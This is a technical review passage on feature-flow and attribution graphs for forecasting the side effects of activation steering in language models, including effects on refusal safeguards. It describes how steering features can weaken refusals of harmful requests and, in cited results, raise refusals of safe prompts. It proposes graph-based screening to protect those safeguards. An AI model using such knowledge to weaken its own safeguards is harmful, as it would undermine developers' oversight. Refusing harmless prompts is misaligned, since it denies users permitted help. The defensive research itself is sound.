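*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs from decoder similarity alone. The method starts with a feature in the residual stream after some layer and looks for its closest match at each of three earlier points: the stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature passed through the layer unchanged, while one only in the attention or MLP output suggests that the layer created it. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a graph of where the feature came from.

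They tested the edges on Gemma-2-2B by removing an active predecessor and checking whether the later feature switched off. It switched off much more often when they removed the most similar predecessor than when they removed one chosen at random from the five most similar, so similarity carries some information about cause. Removing one predecessor had less effect when other predecessors were also active, as expected if several paths feed the same feature.

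These graphs are less suited to forecasting side effects. The search traces a feature back to its likeliest sources, but forecasting side effects requires finding the later features it affects. A feature that slightly affects fifty others might be the closest match for only one of them, so the graph could miss the rest. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A similarity of 0.8 does not mean that raising one feature by 10 raises the other by 8.

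Laptev and colleagues also used the graphs for steering. To stop the model from writing about advanced physics, they picked ten features by hand, then used the graphs to find related features in other layers. Weakening features across several layers suppressed the topic with less damage to the text than steering only the original ten, and the result was less sensitive to the steering strength. When they promoted a topic instead, steering several layers made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

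The flow graph paper suggests that its graphs help engineers understand and predict the outcome of steering. In its example, steering a religion feature shifted the output toward biblical text, and the feature's graph contained related features in earlier layers. The researchers used the graph to explain a result they already had. They did not record predictions before steering and count how many came true.

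### Choosing vectors by their measured effects

Chalnev and colleagues came closer to forecasting with their linear map from steering vectors to changes in features. The map gives total effects, including those that pass through generated text, so each entry is already a forecast and should not be used in a path calculation.

They build a vector for target feature j as

s = mⱼ / ‖mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

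Here M and b are the map's matrix and constant term, and mⱼ is the column of M for feature j. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing along mⱼ has the largest predicted effect on the target. The second term counteracts changes that occur regardless of the steering direction.

The formula doesn't explicitly limit effects on other features. Chalnev and colleagues argue that the training data limits them indirectly, because they increased the strength of every training vector until the model's prediction error reached the same limit. Suppose two vectors raise the target equally per unit of strength, but one disturbs the rest of the model more and reaches the error limit at a strength of 20 instead of 40. Its recorded effect on the target is half as large, so the map favors the other vector.

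The more obvious approach, solving for a vector that raises the target and leaves every other feature unchanged, scored on average only a third as high as their formula. On the wedding topic, it scored 0.06 and their formula scored 0.54. This is probably because the map contains errors, and requiring exactly zero change in thousands of features makes the solution fit those errors. An engineer might do better by protecting a few important features and accepting small changes in the rest.

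Correcting for side effects can cause new ones. When the researchers steered with the correction term alone at a strength of 100, almost every passage contained a proper noun. The method's advantage was also smaller in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where the designed vectors averaged 0.34 and vectors from contrasting prompts averaged 0.25. The designed vectors did worse on four of the nine topics and roughly tied on a fifth.

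### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the most detailed graphs, which trace how an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku arrive at a particular next token. The researchers used transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation, and the researchers can trace direct effects from one feature to the next.

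Replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoder features reproduced its most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoders' errors and freeze two parts of the computation at their original values, namely where attention looks and how much normalization rescales the stream. The modified model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

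A = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the weight of all the linear paths between them.

For steering, the weight matters more than the contribution. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, its contribution is 0.6, but raising the activation by another 5 should add 1.5 to the target's input. A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing and does not appear in the graph, although steering it could have a large effect. A developer who wants to forecast the effects of steering therefore has to compute weights for inactive features too.

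Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output token, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by only 20%. This method keeps the wrong nodes for predicting side effects. On a recipe prompt, for example, a path to a refusal feature has almost no influence on the next word, so pruning would remove it. A developer would need to prune by influence on the safeguards instead.

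#### How interventions tested the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by setting groups of features to the opposite of their activations and observing how downstream features changed. In one test, the model had to complete an acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed later features for writing "DA", as the graph indicated.

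Another test used the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path changed, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would be correct if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed which path would change but could not be used to predict the new answer reliably.

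The researchers describe the results across prompts as generally in qualitative agreement with the graphs, with some deviations. These tests are also easier than predicting the effects of ordinary steering. The researchers froze attention patterns during the interventions, whereas ordinary steering can change them. In the acronym test, they also chose, for each intervention, the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output.

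*DifFRACT* (2026) compares predicted and measured effects more quantitatively in FLUX.1, an image-generation model. It checks the influence that an attribution graph predicts between two features against the measured effect of removing one of them. Larger predictions generally went with larger effects, but pairs with similar predictions could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more, especially where the predicted influence was small or moderate. Such a graph could help rank candidates for testing, but it could not support a claim that a side effect will stay below a set limit.

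#### Later work and general weights

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since applied it to models that read images. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes edges the same way, by carrying a small change through the model's fixed computation to the input of a later feature. Memory is still a constraint, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

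Each of these graphs describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for weights that hold across prompts, using the overlap between one feature's decoder directions and a later feature's encoder. Many of the largest weights connected unrelated concepts, which the researchers call interference. Such a weight has no effect if the two features are never active together, so the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the features are active together. This made many of the connections easier to interpret.

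That correction could be a mistake in a graph used for steering, because steering creates combinations of active features that ordinary text does not contain. Suppose a scam feature and a recipe feature are never active together on ordinary text, but have a weight of 2 between them. The correction sets the weight to zero, but an engineer who raises the scam feature by 10 on a recipe prompt would still add 20 to the recipe feature's input. Connections that look like harmless interference may therefore cause side effects. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

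### A graph of neurons used in training

*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph for a different purpose. Its nodes are the individual numbers in a model's activation vector, which the paper calls neurons. An edge joins two neurons whose values follow similar patterns across a set of safety prompts. The edges have no direction and do not show what happens if someone changes a neuron.

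The graph adds a penalty to the SAE's training loss. For a decoder direction f, the penalty is

Σ Aᵤᵥ (fᵤ/√kᵤ − fᵥ/√kᵥ)²

summed over all connected pairs of neurons u and v. Aᵤᵥ is the weight of their edge, and kᵤ is the total weight of u's edges. The penalty grows when a direction gives very different values to neurons that usually vary together. Yeon and colleagues reason that a behavior such as refusal is spread over many neurons, and that an ordinary SAE may break it into fragments.

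In the same steering system on Llama-3-8B, using an SAE with the penalty instead of one without it widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 58.8 to 78.9 points on JailbreakBench and from 57.3 to 74.1 points on HarmBench. Steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 79.4% to 75.9% without the penalty and to 74.7% with it, so the penalty did not reduce this side effect.

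Much of the protection against side effects came from gates that switch steering on only for risky text. With the graph penalty but no gates, math accuracy fell to 65.7%. The developers also chose their steering directions partly by testing them on validation prompts and counting harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The graph did not predict those effects, and it has no edges between features, so it cannot be used to trace a cascade from one feature to another.

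### When effects do not add up

A path calculation also assumes that the effect of steering two features is the sum of their separate effects. Any difference is called an interaction:

Interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

The Phi-3 trial by O'Brien and colleagues allows a rough check, because they clamped two refusal features to 12 both separately and together.

| Phi-3 Mini, in percent | No steering | Feature 22373 | Feature 20528 | Forecast from adding the two changes | Both features |
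|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts refused | 6.03 | 68.36 | 19.47 | 81.80 | 90.26 |
| GSM8K | 82.50 | 35.56 | 76.88 | 29.94 | 8.34 |

The interaction lowered the model's math score by almost 22 points more than a developer would expect from the separate tests. This could happen even if the features don't interact inside the model. If many answers are already close to failing, a small additional change can make them fail even when the internal changes add up perfectly. A developer forecasting behavior from the separate tests would make the same error in either case.

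Other evidence is less clear. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features with four common statistical methods and steered with between 100 and 1,500 of the top-ranked ones. Adding features usually raised success at first on tasks such as changing sentiment and reducing toxicity, but success then leveled off or fell, and no method improved steadily.

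They then kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets steered better than the top 100, although a few may have done so by chance given the number of draws.

These results could occur even if the features' effects simply add up. For example, if three features contribute +5, +3 and −2, the total rises from 5 to 8 and then falls to 6 without any interaction. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to features with weak or negative effects. Proving an interaction would require steering the same features separately and together. The results still show that a developer cannot assume that steering more features will make a safeguard stronger.

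*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) looked for interactions directly by training a second network to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from its features, using both simple weights and products of pairs of features. This reduced the error by about 23%, and the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction. A graph with simple weights might therefore capture most of what this network found, although a small share of the reconstruction can still matter for behavior.

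Claflin also clamped a feature from the second network and measured the scores of formal and casual words. The effect of formality depended on whether the words were emotional (p = 0.027). He had chosen this feature from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to the test conditions, so the result is evidence that such interactions exist but not that they are common.

Even a single feature's effect can be nonlinear in steering strength. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features at one, two and four standard deviations on multiple-choice questions. For 8,256 pairs of a selected feature and a question, the shift in the answer margin grew at each step in only 51.8% of cases. For randomly chosen active features, the figure was 46.6%. If the three shifts were unrelated, they would be in increasing order one time in six, so strength clearly matters, but a linear graph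 would predict growth at every step whenever the effect is nonzero.

### Using a graph before steering

A developer could combine these methods in the following procedure.

1. List the behaviors to protect, such as refusing disguised harmful requests, and find features whose steering changes them.
2. Estimate the edges from each candidate feature to those safeguard features on prompts like the ones users will send, including prompts where the candidate is inactive.
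3. Forecast the changes at the planned strength, with thresholds, and flag every candidate that weakens a safeguard on some group of prompts.
4. Choose a candidate without such a path, or add a counter-adjustment.
5. Write down the forecasts, then steer features that played no part in building the graph and compare the results.

Starting with a safeguard and searching backward takes the least work. Chalnev and colleagues built a visualization tool for doing this with measured effects. A user selects a feature and sees which other features raise its activation when steered.

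A counter-adjustment can protect a safeguard if no suitable candidate is free of side effects. Let m be the direction that most increases the target and g the direction that most increases the safeguard feature. The vector

v = m − (m · g / ‖g‖²) g

has no predicted effect on the safeguard, because v · g = 0. If m and g have a cosine of 0.3, v keeps about 95% of the target effect at the same length. With a cosine of 0.9, it keeps only 44%, and the developer would have to steer more than twice as hard for the same benefit. That could cause new side effects elsewhere.

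Thresholds can also make the adjustment inaccurate. In the earlier example, the matrix predicts that D will rise by 2.8, so lowering B by 3.5 should cancel the change. But if C stops at zero, D still rises by 0.8 after that adjustment, and canceling the change fully requires lowering B by 4.5. Lowering B works only if B is not part of the target effect.

The graph is useful only if it predicts the effects of new interventions. Suppose a developer steers 200 new features and 10 of them reduce refusals of harmful requests by more than 5 points. The developer had used the graph to flag 40 features beforehand, including 8 of those 10.

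| | Refusals fell by more than 5 points | No such fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 158 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Choosing an unflagged feature lowers the risk from 5% to 1.25%, so the graph is a useful screen, but the developer should still test the chosen feature. The estimate is imprecise, since finding 8 of 10 harmful features is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. The developer should also compare the graph with simpler forecasts, such as decoder overlap with the safeguard features, because the graph is worth building only if it predicts better than they do.

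No published study appears to have run such a test for safety side effects. Duan's study comes closest on forecasting, but it doesn't use a graph or examine safety behavior. Yeon and colleagues measure safety behavior but do not forecast it from their graph. Very recent or unpublished work may have gone further.

### Obstacles

The number of feature combinations grows quickly with group size. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion groups of three. Measuring the effect of each feature alone is manageable, but measuring an interaction requires steering that particular combination. A developer can limit the work by testing only combinations of features that will be used together.

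Edge weights also vary between prompts. If steering A raises a refusal feature by 0.5 per unit on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the average weight is zero and the graph shows no edge, even though steering A would weaken refusals on half of the prompts. This could happen in practice, since Hoang and colleagues found that effects in one consistent direction were rare. Developers could store the range of weights for each type of prompt and flag features based on their worst case, but this would cause more false alarms.

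Some paths run through information that no feature represents. Attribution graphs include nodes for the transcoders' errors, but these nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can show how an existing error affects the output but not how steering changes the error. A safeguard that depends partly on this missing information could weaken even if the activation of every safeguard feature in the graph stays the same, so the final comparison has to measure refusals and other behavior as well as feature activations.

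Effects that require three or more features are the hardest to predict. In the Qwen steering grids, turning down three features together sometimes garbled a recipe, though turning down any one of them did not. A graph built from single-feature tests would not have predicted this, and one built from tests of pairs might not have either. A developer who steers several features at once therefore has to test the full combination, on enough prompts to catch a failure that occurs in one output in ten.
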